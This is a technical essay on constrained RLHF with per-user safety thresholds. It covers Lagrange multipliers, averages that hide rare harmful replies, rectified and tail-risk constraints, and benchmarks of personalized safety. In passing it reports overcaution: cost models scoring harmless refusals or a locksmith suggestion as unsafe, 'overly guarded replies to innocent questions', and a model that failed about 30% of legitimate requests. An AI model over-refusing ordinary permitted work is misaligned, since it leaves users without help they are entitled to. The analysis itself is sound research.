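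The choice between a shared and a per-user budget depends a good deal on who suffers the harm. When the model helps someone write a defamatory post or plan a burglary, the victims are other people, and the total harm matters more than which user asked. A shared multiplier is then the natural policy, as a single price is for tradable pollution permits. When the harm falls on the user, for example through bad medical advice or encouragement of self-harm, concentrating it on a few people is much worse than spreading it thinly. The people whose feedback rewards such responses may also be those least able to withstand them, as the 2024 experiment with gameable users suggests. The cost model in Safe RLHF combines both kinds of harm in one score, so under a single budget, a reduction in one user's defamatory posts can offset encouragement of self-harm for another user.

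## One constraint per user, and what an average still hides

When each user has a separate constraint, safe responses to one user can no longer offset harmful responses to another. Each user then needs a separate multiplier, and some of these may never converge. Each constraint also still limits only the average over one user's responses, which can hide a good deal of harm.

### One multiplier per user

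Let $d_u$ be the threshold for user $u$. The problem is

$$\max_{\{\pi_u\}}\; \sum_u w_u\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_u}[r_u] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_u\|\pi_0)\Big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi_u}[c] \le d_u \;\text{ for every } u$$

Multiplying both sides of user $u$'s constraint by the weight $w_u$ changes nothing about which policies satisfy it, and gives the Lagrangian

$$\sum_u w_u\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_u}[r_u - \lambda_u c] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_u\|\pi_0) + \lambda_u d_u\Big)$$

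Each user's best policy is the Gibbs distribution from the shared-budget problem, with $\lambda_u$ in place of $\lambda$. Without the scaling by $w_u$, each user's multiplier would be $w_u\lambda_u$, which is a million times smaller when there are a million equally weighted users.

Huang and colleagues analyse one policy under several constraints, each with its own multiplier, and their results cover this case if the user counts as part of the prompt. The results require that some single policy meet all the constraints with some margin. A policy that can respond differently to each user can do this as long as each user's constraint can be met with some margin on its own. The multipliers also do not interact. In their formulas, the term that would link $\lambda_A$ to $\lambda_B$ is the covariance of the two users' costs over responses to the same prompt, which is zero because every prompt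 comes from one user. A developer can therefore solve for A's multiplier of 1 and B's multiplier of 3 separately.

The closest experiment on separate multipliers is in *Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning* (Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant, 2026), which studies a router that sends each request to a cheap or an expensive language model. The router has to keep a required share of responses satisfactory to the user, and its multiplier rises after unsatisfactory ones. In a simulation of three users who sent identical requests but had different preferences, a router with separate preference estimates and multipliers for each user spent less than one that pooled everyone's data, and both met the requirement. The routers differed in their preference estimates as well as their multipliers, so it is unclear how much of the saving came from the separate multipliers.

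### Separate adapters and shared weights

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains on top of a frozen base model. If every user has a separate adapter, each user's term in the Lagrangian contains only that user's adapter and multiplier, so the developer can retrain one user's adapter or tighten one user's threshold without affecting anyone else.

In a design like P-RLHF, the users share the network's weights $\theta$ and differ only in a short embedding $e_u$. The training step for the shared weights follows the gradient

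$$\sum_u w_u\,\nabla_\theta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\theta,e_u}}[r_u - \lambda_u c] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta,e_u}\|\pi_0)\Big)$$

User B's multiplier now affects the weights that produce A's responses. As a simplification, suppose the log-odds of a harmful response to user $u$ are $a + b_u$, where $a$ is shared and $b_u$ is specific to user $u$. B's cost has the same gradient with respect to $a$ and $b_B$, so a step that lowers $a$ by 0.1 also lowers $b_B$ by 0.1. B's log-odds fall by 0.2 and A's fall by 0.1, although A's constraint has not changed. Further training on A's data can raise $b_A$ and undo the effect if the embedding can separate the two users.

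If the embedding cannot separate the users at all, the effect is permanent. Suppose the model can only give users A and B from the two-user example the same harm rate. With both thresholds at 10%, both users have a 10% harm rate. Tightening B's threshold to 5% lowers both rates to 5%. A's constraint then has slack, so A's multiplier is zero. B's multiplier is 5.5, compared with 3.7 if B had a separate adapter. Real networks with user embeddings fall between these two cases, and no published measurement appears to show where.

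Shared weights also weaken the theoretical guarantees. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) studies one model under several constraints, each with its own multiplier. If the model can take any distribution over responses, the problem is concave and has the Gibbs solution. If the policy is a neural network, the problem is no longer concave in the weights, and the paper's algorithm reaches only a neighbourhood of the best solution. The size of that neighbourhood depends on estimation error and on what the network can represent. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) reduces the difficulty by adding a quadratic penalty on violations to the usual linear one, which performed better in its fine-tuning experiments.

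### Users who cannot meet their constraint

The usual dual update for one user, with step size $\eta$, is

$$\lambda_u \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_u + \eta\,(C_u - d_u)\big)$$

Suppose that even the safest responses available to a user have an average cost 0.5 above the threshold. Every update then raises the multiplier by at least $0.5\eta$, so with $\eta = 0.1$ it passes 50 after 1,000 updates. Dai and colleagues divide the objective by $1+\lambda$, which would leave the user's reward with about 2% of its original weight. The responses would lose nearly all personalization and still violate the constraint.

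Errors in the cost model could produce such users. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* gives an example in which someone wants sensitive information from government databases, and the response flatly refuses, calling social engineering dangerous and unethical. Safe RLHF's cost model rated the refusal unsafe, which the paper attributes to the model's sensitivity to keywords. If most of a person's prompts draw refusals like this one, there may be no policy that reaches an average cost of zero for that person. This could happen to a security trainer or to a nurse who asks about overdoses.

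Users who can only just meet their constraint also get large multipliers. As Latham and Moharrami note, a policy that satisfies the constraint with slack $\rho$ bounds the best multiplier. Write $J_u$ for the user's reward minus the KL penalty, $J_u^*$ for its best value under the constraint and $\tilde\pi$ for the policy with slack. The Lagrangian at the best multiplier has maximum $J_u^*$, and $\tilde\pi$ scores at least $J_u(\tilde\pi) + \lambda_u^*\rho$, so

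$$\lambda_u^* \le \frac{J_u^* - J_u(\tilde\pi)}{\rho}$$

In the two-user example, a policy that never gives harmful responses has an objective of −0.105 and, at the 10% threshold, a slack of 0.10. B's objective at that threshold is 0.30, so the bound on B's multiplier is (0.30 + 0.105) / 0.10 = 4.05, and the actual multiplier is 3. At a threshold of 1%, the bound is 6.4 and the multiplier is 5.4. At a threshold of zero, the policy has no slack, and there is no bound because every finite multiplier leaves some probability on the harmful response.

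Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant keep the multiplier from growing without limit by assuming a fallback model whose satisfaction rate is known and exceeds the target. Their bound on the multiplier is about 6 divided by the difference between the two rates. With a target of 80%, the bound is about 60 if the fallback satisfies the user 90% of the time, and about 600 if it does so 81% of the time. The natural fallback for a harm constraint is a refusal, but it works only if the cost model scores refusals well below the user's threshold.

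A runaway multiplier damages only one user's model if each user has a separate adapter, but it affects everyone if users share weights. If 999 users have multipliers of 1 and one user's has reached 1,000, that user accounts for about half of the total weight on cost. *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) describes more generally how multipliers reweight the training data towards the points where the constraint is hardest to satisfy. According to *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019), large multipliers, and large swings in them, can make learning unstable.

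One remedy is to cap each user's multiplier. Boero and colleagues prove, for constraints on individual data points, that a cap is equivalent to relaxing the constraints with a penalty proportional to the amount of relaxation, and the same argument applies to users. A user whose multiplier stays below the cap keeps the original threshold, and a user whose multiplier would exceed the cap gets a looser one. Hounie and colleagues instead penalize the square of the relaxation. The best relaxation is then proportional to the multiplier, so every user with a binding constraint gets some relaxation.

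Capping the multiplier can loosen the constraint both for users whose constraint can't be met and for users who strongly want harmful responses. If the cap is 2, user A keeps a multiplier of 1 and a harm rate of 10%, but user B's harm rate rises to 23.2%. B's constraint was achievable, and B gets a looser limit only because of a strong preference for harmful responses. Before relaxing a user's constraint, a developer could use the cost model to score plain refusals to that user's own prompts. If the refusals exceed the threshold, the problem is the threshold or the cost model.

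### A shared budget with a ceiling for each user

A developer can keep the shared budget and add a ceiling $\bar d$ on each user's average cost. Let $\lambda$ be the multiplier for the population constraint and $\mu_u$ the multiplier for user $u$'s ceiling. The Lagrangian is

$$\sum_u w_u\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_u}[r_u] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_u\|\pi_0)\Big) - \lambda\Big(\sum_u w_u\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_u}[c] - d\Big) - \sum_u w_u\,\mu_u\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_u}[c] - \bar d\big)$$

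Collecting the terms for one user gives the score $r_u - (\lambda + \mu_u)c$, where $\mu_u$ is positive only for users at the ceiling.

In the two-user example, adding a 15% ceiling lowers B's harm rate from 17.3% to 15%. The population budget still allows an average of 10%, so A's rate rises from 2.7% to 5%. A has no ceiling multiplier, and A's rate therefore determines $\lambda$:

$$\log\frac{0.05}{0.95} = \log\frac{1}{9} + 1 - \lambda \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda \approx 1.75$$

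The same equation for B, with a gain of 3 and a rate of 15%, gives $\lambda + \mu_B \approx 2.54$, so $\mu_B \approx 0.79$.

| Arrangement | Weight on cost for A | Weight on cost for B | A's harm rate | B's harm rate | Average objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget | 2.37 | 2.37 | 2.7% | 17.3% | 0.240 |
| Shared budget and 15% ceiling | 1.75 | 2.54 | 5% | 15% | 0.236 |
| Separate constraints | 1 | 3 | 10% | 10% | 0.200 |

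The ceiling keeps almost nine tenths of what the shared budget gained over separate constraints. It also protects A from changes in B's reward. Under the plain shared budget, doubling B's gain to 6 cut A's rate to 0.2%. With the ceiling, A's rate stays at 5%, $\lambda$ stays at 1.75, and only $\mu_B$ changes, rising to 3.79. Users below the ceiling can still gain by exaggerating, but users at the ceiling cannot.

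The benefit is largest in the extreme case, where a 2% budget allowed 1% of users to receive harmful responses 99% of the time. A 10% ceiling cuts that group's rate to 10%, while the rate for the other 99% of users rises from about 1% to 1.9%.

The two multipliers have separate meanings only if the per-user ceiling is higher than the population budget. If the ceiling and budget are both 10% in the example, the equations require only $\lambda + \mu_A = 1$ and $\lambda + \mu_B = 3$, so $\lambda$ can be anything from 0 to 1. The responses are the same for all these values, so a developer who logged $\lambda$ as the penalty on harm would be recording an arbitrary number. With a higher ceiling, at least one user is below it, and that user's rate determines $\lambda$.

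### What one user's average conceals

Suppose a user receives 100 replies, and the cost model scores 99 of them at −10 and one at +10. The mean is −9.8, far below the threshold of −3 used in the later rounds of Safe RLHF. The multiplier is therefore zero by complementary slackness, and training does nothing to discourage the harmful reply. The constraint would still be met with 35 replies at +10, since the other 65 at −10 would bring the mean to exactly −3.

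A more careful test of the mean does not help. The test in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* computes a high-probability upper bound on the average cost, so this user would pass with enough data.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) named this problem safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. Their example has two prompts whose responses have costs of −10 and +5. The average of −2.5 satisfies a threshold of 0 even though one of the responses is unsafe. They also found the effect in trained models. The Alpaca-7B version that Dai and colleagues released had an average cost of −12.50 on the test prompts, yet about one output in eleven had a cost above zero.

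In a more direct test, Peng and colleagues started from a model whose average cost was already below the threshold but which gave unsafe responses to nearly half of the prompts. Further training with the average constraint did not make it safer, whereas training with a constraint on each response steadily reduced the number of unsafe responses.

That work compares prompts, not users, and its models have one reward for everyone, so applying it to personalized training is an inference. The arithmetic is the same if the prompts all come from one person, such as someone who asks for 99 recipes and then for advice on stopping a medication. But no study appears to have measured how often a real user's average hides harm this way.

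The constraint applies to the model's expected cost for a user, so the replies the user actually receives can still exceed the limit by chance. Under the 15% ceiling, B expects 3 harmful replies in 20, but about 7% of users like B would get 6 or more. Anjarlekar and colleagues tested a router that constrained only expected satisfaction, and it did not meet their requirement on realized responses as reliably as they had specified. Their own router almost never met the requirement without a safety buffer above the target.

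### Counting only the harm

Peng and colleagues propose rectified policy optimization (RePO), which replaces the cost $c$ with $\max(c, 0)$. Every safe response then counts as zero, so it cannot offset an unsafe one. In the two-prompt example, this raises the average from −2.5 to +2.5. Requiring the rectified average to be zero means requiring every response to be safe.

In each training step, RePO sorts a batch of responses into safe and unsafe. It trains on reward alone for the safe ones and on the combined score $(r - \lambda c)/(1+\lambda)$ for the unsafe ones. It then raises $\lambda$ by an amount proportional to the batch's average rectified cost, up to a maximum.

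| Starting model | Training method | Outputs within the safety limit (cost model) | Safe outputs (GPT-4) | Change in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | 90.58% | 51.16% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | 96.08% | 72.03% | +1.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | 76.74% | 45.91% | −1.20 |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | 91.46% | 68.60% | +0.16 |

On Alpaca-7B, the two methods' average costs were close, at −12.50 and −13.85, but RePO produced less than half as many unsafe outputs. The first column of percentages comes from the same cost model that guided RePO's training, which may bias the results in RePO's favor. GPT-4, used as an independent judge, gave lower percentages throughout but the same ranking. For Alpaca-7B, Peng and colleagues used the model Dai and colleagues released, so differences in training set-up may explain part of the gap. Peng and colleagues trained both Llama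 models themselves, so that comparison is the cleaner test of rectification.

Rectifying the cost also helps personalization, which follows from the Gibbs formula. The ordinary penalty favours a safe response with a cost of −12 over one with a cost of −8 by $4\lambda$ points, even though both are safe, so a user may receive overly guarded replies to innocent questions. With the rectified cost, both responses have a penalty of zero, and the choice between them depends on the user's preferences.

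The drawback is that the usual theory of multipliers no longer applies. A rectified cost cannot be negative, so no policy can satisfy the constraint with the slack that the theory requires (Slater's condition), and the bound on the multiplier derived above is infinite. Peng and colleagues accordingly describe their $\lambda$ as a penalty that never decreases, even when the model becomes safer. It no longer measures how much reward a slightly looser limit on harm would gain.

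Allowing a small positive average, such as 0.05, would restore the condition for any user who has at least one safe response to every prompt. The multiplier could then fall again when the user's average was below the limit. The user with one harmful reply in 100 has a rectified average of 0.1, which would violate a limit of 0.05. This version is derived, and Peng and colleagues did not test it.

Rectification also depends heavily on where the cost model places zero. If the model scores a harmful reply at −0.5, that reply incurs no penalty, whereas the ordinary cost would still favour safer alternatives whenever the multiplier was positive. Safe RLHF's cost model misclassified about 15% of responses in the later rounds, so this would not be rare. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* rejects limits on each response on the grounds that they turn training into a search for the worst violation, which makes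 optimization brittle. Its own penalty on the average cost avoids this problem but again lets safe replies offset harmful ones, so the user with a mean of −9.8 would incur no penalty.

### Limits on the tail

Several other limits fall between limiting the average cost and limiting the cost of the single worst reply. The simplest restricts how often harmful replies occur. Hounie and colleagues object that such a limit ignores severity, so it permits arbitrarily large violations as long as they are rare. Another option is to limit the average cost of the worst few percent of replies, called conditional value at risk (CVaR). The table applies each limit to the user with one reply at +10 and to a user with 35 such replies. All their other replies cost −10.

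| What the constraint limits | Limit | 1 harmful reply in 100 | 35 harmful replies in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | −3 | −9.8 (passes) | −3 (passes) |
| Mean rectified cost | 0 | 0.1 (fails) | 3.5 (fails) |
| Share of harmful replies | 5% | 1% (passes) | 35% (fails) |
| Mean of the worst 5% | −3 | −6 (passes) | +10 (fails) |
| Mean of the worst 1% | −3 | +10 (fails) | +10 (fails) |

Constraining the average cost of the worst 5% of replies can still miss a harmful reply, because four replies at −10 within that 5% offset it. The constraint catches the harmful reply only when the tail is narrow enough to exclude enough of these low-cost replies.

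Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, constrain the whole distribution of costs. Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), ranks the costs of the reference policy's responses from lowest to highest, does the same for the trained model, and compares the two lists position by position. If the trained model's cost is no higher at any position, it is safer in a strong sense known as first-order stochastic dominance. Let $Q_0(q)$ and $Q_\pi(q)$ be the costs at position $q$, where $q$ runs from 0 to 1, and let $w(q)$ be a set of weights. The constraint is

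$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(Q_0(q) - Q_\pi(q),\, 0\big)\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa$$

Equal weights correspond to the mean, and weights on the top positions alone correspond to CVaR.

The formula counts improvements but not deteriorations. With equal weights and $\kappa = 10$, a model that lowered the cost by 12 at the safest 90% of positions and raised it by 20 at the worst 10% would score 10.8 and pass. Chittepu and colleagues state that the constraint guarantees a lower risk only if the deteriorations vanish, and they report that deteriorations typically approach zero near convergence. Putting all the weight on the worst 10% would make this model fail.

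One experiment compared Safe RLHF with several sets of weights for training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model. According to the cost model, 97% of responses were safe with CVaR weights, 93% with Safe RLHF and 92% with equal weights. The CVaR model nevertheless had a higher average cost than the Safe RLHF model, so ranking the two by average cost puts them in the wrong order. The CVaR model also scored lower on helpfulness.

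On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts, the CVaR model's advantage over Safe RLHF nearly disappeared. GPT-4o-mini judged the CVaR model's response less harmful in 28.6% of cases and more harmful in 24.9%, a gap smaller than the variation between training runs.

RAD's experiments use one reward and one constraint for all users. Giving each user a separate constraint would create a problem, because RAD measures improvement relative to the reference policy. If the reference responses to a gardener's prompts all have a cost of −10, an improvement of 10 requires −20, which may be impossible. If another user's reference responses have a cost of +15, the same improvement leaves them at +5, which is still harmful. An absolute limit on the tail of each user's cost distribution avoids this, but the tail would be estimated from very little data, since the worst 5% of 20 responses is a single response.

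## Choosing the threshold: the same for everyone or different for each user

Every constraint so far compares an average cost with a threshold, which the worked examples took as given. In practice a developer has to choose the threshold, and with separate constraints, has to choose one for each user. Cost scores have no natural unit, so it is hard to tell how much harm a particular threshold permits.

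### What a threshold of −3 permits

Dai and colleagues introduced the threshold to control the probability of harmful responses, but it limits the average cost, which is only loosely related to that probability. The label terms in the cost model's loss treat $\sigma(c)$ as the probability that an annotator would call a response with cost $c$ unsafe, so a cost of −3 corresponds to about 5%. An average cost of −3 doesn't determine the share of unsafe responses. If every response has a cost of −3, about 5% are unsafe by this measure, but if half have a cost of −10 and half have a cost of +4, about 49% are. The 2.45% harm rate after the third round of Safe RLHF came from crowdworkers' labels and could not have been calculated from the threshold.

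The scale also shifted between the three rounds, partly because Dai and colleagues added a penalty on large scores to the loss only in the second and third. To compare models from different rounds, they trained another cost model on data from all three and scored every model with it. A developer who wants thresholds to keep their meaning over time similarly needs to score every model on a common scale.

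The zero of the cost scale matters as much as its unit. Latham and Moharrami note that if a score is fitted to comparisons, adding an amount $b(x)$ that depends only on the prompt changes none of the comparisons but shifts the average score by the average of $b(x)$. A policy can therefore meet a threshold under one cost model and miss it under another, even if the two models give the same result on every comparison.

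With one average for the whole population, a developer can correct for this by adjusting $d$ until the harm rate looks right. This doesn't work with a separate average for each user. Suppose the offset is +2 on medical prompts and −2 on gardening prompts. A nurse whose prompts are 80% medical has an average cost 1.2 points too high, while a gardener whose prompts are 10% medical has one 1.6 points too low. The same threshold is therefore 2.8 points stricter for the nurse than for the gardener. The offset cancels from the Gibbs formula, but it still raises the nurse's multiplier and lowers the gardener's.

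Safe RLHF's safety labels remove most of this freedom because they tie the scores for all prompts to the same border between safe and unsafe. However, they determine a score's sign better than its size. If every response to a gardening prompt is safe, the loss on the labels keeps falling as the scores become more negative. How far below zero the scores settle depends on the penalty on large scores and the length of training. This affects any user with mixed prompts. At a threshold of 0, offsetting one harmful reply that scores +10 takes two safe replies at −5 but only one at −10.

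*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* illustrates the risk of training a cost model without labels. It uses the comparison loss without the extra terms of Safe RLHF, yet treats a cost of 0 as the line between harmless and harmful. Its probabilistic guarantee therefore applies to a line whose position the training data do not determine.

### A cost between 0 and 1

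*Certifiable Safe RLHF* argues that labels cannot reliably anchor the scores when the same loss also includes comparisons. When annotators compare two harmless responses, the loss raises the score of the slightly less safe one, possibly above zero. With $k$ responses to a prompt there are $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons and only $k$ labels, so the comparisons should outweigh the labels as $k$ grows. The paper gives a five-response example in which a safe response gets a positive cost. The counting argument is weaker for the loss that Dai and colleagues published, because each pair contributes one comparison term and two label terms, so the label terms outnumber the comparisons two to one for any $k$.

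The cost model does make errors, and they cluster by subject. In one of the paper's examples, someone writing a book asks how a character could pick a lock, and Safe RLHF's cost model scores the response, which advises calling a locksmith, as unsafe. If words such as "lock" raise the cost regardless of what the response recommends, the effect resembles the offset $b(x)$, and a crime novelist would have a stricter limit than other users for no good reason.

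The paper's alternative is a classifier trained only on safe and unsafe labels, with outputs between 0 and 1. If its probabilities are accurate, the average output is the expected share of unsafe responses, so a threshold of 0.02 means that at most 2% of responses are expected to be unsafe. This is much easier to explain to a user or a regulator than a threshold of −3. The classifier agreed with human safety judgments about 92% of the time.

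A cost that is easy to interpret may be harder to train on. When Dai and colleagues used the raw scores of a safety classifier as the cost, harmlessness improved much less than with their own cost model. One could instead train on the Safe RLHF cost at several thresholds, have people label samples from each model, and keep the loosest threshold whose harm rate is acceptable. Nobody has tested choosing a separate threshold for each user this way, which would require enough labelled responses for each user.

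### Limits relative to the reference policy

Another way around the missing zero is to limit the change in cost. Latham and Moharrami state the idea for a reward that must rise by some minimum amount. For a cost that must fall by at least $\Delta$, it becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c] - \Delta$$

Both averages use the same prompts, so $b(x)$ cancels. Latham and Moharrami stress that this constraint differs from an absolute threshold. The 10% threshold in the two-user example is equivalent to a relative limit with $\Delta = 0$, because the reference policy also gives harmful responses 10% of the time. For a user whose reference rate was 30%, the same relative limit would permit 30%.

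Latham and Moharrami's experiment uses a third kind of limit. The experiment uses about 74,000 training comparisons from the public Safe RLHF data, with two candidate responses per prompt, and maximizes a safety score subject to a floor on helpfulness. The floor is set 70% of the way from the reference policy's helpfulness score to the best score available among the candidates. The reference policy scored −0.887, the floor was −0.647, and the trained policy reached −0.648. Latham and Moharrami say the floor has no outside calibration, since the learned scores define both points it is set between.

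Applied to one user's cost, the rule would be

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c] - 0.7\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c] - c_u^{\min}\big)$$

where $c_u^{\min}$ is the average cost of the safest available responses to that user's prompts. Neither an offset nor a change of scale affects this limit, and every user can meet it, including the users in the previous section whose multipliers would otherwise grow forever. But, like RAD's constraint, it is most lenient where the reference policy is worst. If the safest responses are harmless, a user with a reference harm rate of 30% may receive harmful responses 9% of the time, compared with 0.3% for a user who started at 1%. A relative limit therefore suits a developer who lacks safety labels, or who wants to check that personalization has not made anyone's responses worse. It is a poor choice for deciding how much harm is acceptable.

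### A welfare floor for one group

The main problem that Latham and Moharrami study has two groups of people, each with a separate reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_1] - \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_2] \ge J_{\min}$$

Here $r_1$ is the reward of the target population, $r_2$ is the reward of a protected group, $J_{\min}$ is the group's welfare floor and $\eta$ plays the role of $\beta$. Both groups compare the same pairs of responses, and one policy serves everyone. The protected people decide for themselves what counts as harmful, whereas Safe RLHF leaves this to hired annotators. They need not be users, so the formulation suits harm to others. For instance, the target population might want jokes about a minority, and members of that minority could supply $r_2$.

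As with the shared budget, the guarantee covers only an average, so one member's loss may not show in the single reward that represents the whole group. The guarantee also assumes that the mix of prompts does not change. A cautious version of the algorithm raises the floor by the largest likely error in the estimate of $r_2$, so that the trained policy meets the original floor with high probability. This result assumes, among other things, that the rewards are linear in known features of the text. The floor itself, $J_{\min}$, still needs a justification from outside the data and a score with a fixed zero.

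### Four rules for personal thresholds

Four rules for setting $d_u$ are plausible once the cost has a usable scale. How well each works depends on who suffers the harm, as does the choice between shared and per-user budgets.

| Rule | Harm to the user | Harm to other people |
|---|---|---|
| The same ceiling for everyone | Ignores differences in vulnerability | Simple and hard to game, but heavy users cause more harm in total |
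| Personal thresholds that may only be tighter | Protects people known to be vulnerable | Restricts known risks, though users can hide them |
| Looser thresholds for a verified reason | A profession is weak evidence that the user is safe | Works if the reason makes misuse unlikely |
| Thresholds inferred from behaviour | May detect distress, may misread it | Users can behave in whatever way earns a looser limit |

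When the harm falls on the user, equal thresholds can mean unequal risks. Suppose a bad answer about medication seriously injures one in 10,000 typical users who receive it, but one in 100 users with a certain illness. If 10% of the answers each group receives are bad, the second group's risk of serious injury is a hundred times higher. This is a reason to set tighter thresholds for vulnerable people.

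When responses can harm other people, limiting each user's rate of harmful responses does not limit the total. A 10% limit allows ten harmful responses to someone who sends 100 requests and 1,000 to someone who sends 10,000. Harmless requests, such as asking for recipes, lower a fraudster's rate without reducing the harm to victims. A developer could make the threshold stricter as a user's traffic grows, or set a shared budget for harmful responses with a maximum for each user.

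The two kinds of harm therefore need separate costs instead of a single score. Most of Safe RLHF's 14 harm categories, such as hate speech, terrorism and privacy violation, concern other people, and self-harm is the clearest exception. With separate costs, each user would have two constraints and two multipliers. Latham and Moharrami's extension to several constraints covers this case if a single policy can meet all of them with some margin. A flat refusal usually meets a limit on harm to others, but it may be a poor reply to someone in crisis, so the policy may have to do more than refuse.

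### Evidence that safe limits differ between people

Several benchmarks test whether a response that is safe for most people is dangerous for some. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how much zolpidem, a sleeping pill, is dangerous. A factual answer informs most people but could help someone with depression attempt suicide. The paper's benchmark pairs 157 user profiles, such as pregnancy, an eating disorder or a conviction for arson, with 1,507 requests that are unsafe for people with those profiles. When given both the profile and the request, 18 language models, all from 2024 or earlier, refused 18.6% of the requests on average.

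The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused 63.8% of the risky requests but fulfilled only 69.5% of requests from people described as healthy and without a criminal record. GPT-4o mini refused 7.4% and fulfilled 91.8%. Tighter limits for some people tended to come with worse service for others. Some of the benchmark's labels are also debatable. For example, it labels as risky a request from a person with depression to buy margarita ingredients, but many people with depression would object to a refusal.

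*Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun et al., 2025) introduces a larger benchmark, PENGUIN, with 14,000 scenarios in seven areas of life, such as health, money and relationships. Half come from Reddit posts and half are synthetic. Each scenario combines a question with up to ten facts about the person, including age, emotional state and history of self-harm. Six models answered every question with and without the facts. GPT-4o, which always saw all the facts, then scored each answer from 1 to 5. The average score was 2.79 without the facts and 4.00 with them, a gain of 43.2%.

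The score averages ratings of sensitivity to risk, empathy, and fit with the person's situation. Some of the gain therefore comes from better personalization, and the gain can't be converted into a number of injuries avoided. However, GPT-4o's scores correlated strongly (0.92) with human ratings on 350 cases.

In a test on 1,000 scenarios, the average score was 3.12 with no facts about the person. Adding a single fact raised it to 3.97 for mental health, 3.90 for emotional state, 3.43 for profession and 3.33 for gender. The most useful facts are among the most private, and a developer who wanted to set personal limits for self-harm would need these facts.

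The same concern applies to models that process images. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) lists 12 high-risk areas, including finance, emergencies and caregiving, where a response that looks reasonable can be unsafe if the model lacks information about the user.

### A different threshold or a different cost

These results show that the harm of a response depends on who receives it, which is different from showing that people need different thresholds. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a user asks whether it is selfish to sometimes want everything to stop, and the model replies that it is not selfish to feel overwhelmed and want a pause. The reply scores 5 out of 5 for a 27-year-old joking about work stress and 1 out of 5 for a 19-year-old considering suicide.

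A shared cost model gives this reply the same score for every user, probably a safe one. Tightening the 19-year-old's threshold would raise that user's multiplier, but in the Gibbs formula the multiplier acts only on differences in cost. If the shared cost model rates the casual reassurance and a reply with a crisis hotline as equally safe, no value of $\lambda_u$ makes the hotline reply more likely relative to the reassurance. A tighter threshold makes the model more cautious about replies with a high shared cost, which may not include the reply that endangers this person.

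A personal threshold can replace a personal cost only when users agree on which responses are worse and differ in how much worse. Suppose every harm is $a_u$ times as serious for user $u$, so the user's true cost is $a_u c$. The constraint $\mathbb{E}[a_u c] \le d$ is equivalent to $\mathbb{E}[c] \le d/a_u$. With a cost from 0 to 1 and a limit of 10%, doubling the seriousness tightens the threshold to 5%, as it should. With Safe RLHF's signed cost, doubling the seriousness leaves a threshold of 0 unchanged and loosens a threshold of −3 to −1.5, because it also doubles the credit for safe responses. Personal thresholds of this kind therefore need a cost that gives harmless responses a score of zero.

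*SafeCRS*, which covers film and game recommendations, instead uses a cost that depends on the user and one limit for everyone. It has 20 film sensitivities, such as avoiding gore, and each one puts different weights on a film's published ratings for violence, sex, profanity, drugs and frightening scenes. The weighted rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the film's risk for that person. A specific trigger, such as an animal's death for someone who wants to avoid it, raises the risk to 1 whatever the ratings are. A risk of 0.66 or more is a violation, whoever the user is. The paper's example is a request for a film about a woman who fights monsters, for an eight-year-old who fears guns. *Resident Evil* and *Coraline* both match the plot, but only *Coraline* suits the child.

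Among the top five films that GPT-5.2 recommended, 35.1% violated the user's sensitivity, compared with 1.2% for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained with this cost. The Llama model's top ten included slightly fewer of the films that people had recommended in the original conversations (11.1% against 13.8%). GPT-5.2 had no special training or instructions about safety, so the comparison favors the method, and a film's content is far easier to rate in advance than a reply to someone in distress. Training also used a fixed penalty for violations instead of a multiplier. Still, the method is the clearest working example of a personal cost with a shared threshold, and this combination seems the better design when the harm falls on the user.

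### Exceptions for a verified reason

Looser limits raise a similar question about what should vary. *PALETTE* (Tan, Song et al., 2026) defines personal permission using two sets of requests: those that the general rules permit and those that are legitimate for a given user. Requests in both sets are safe. Requests that break the general rules but are legitimate for this user are "allowed", such as a vaccine researcher's question about a sample of Nipah virus. All other requests are "disallowed", including those that are fine for most people but unsuitable for this user. If a rule permits only tighter limits, no request can be "allowed" in this sense. In the deployment that the paper describes, the provider checks credentials before any exception takes effect.

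An exception of this kind applies to a particular subject, whereas a cost threshold applies to the average over all of a user's requests. Suppose half of a researcher's prompts concern pathogens. Harmful responses add 1 point of reward on those prompts and 3 points on the others, with the same 10% reference rate and $\beta = 1$ as in the two-user example. With a threshold of 10%, 2.7% of responses on pathogens and 17.3% of the others are harmful, the same split as the shared budget gave between A and B. If the developer then verifies the researcher's job and doubles the threshold to 20%, the rates rise to 6.4% and 33.6%. More than four fifths of the additional harmful responses are on subjects unrelated to the job.

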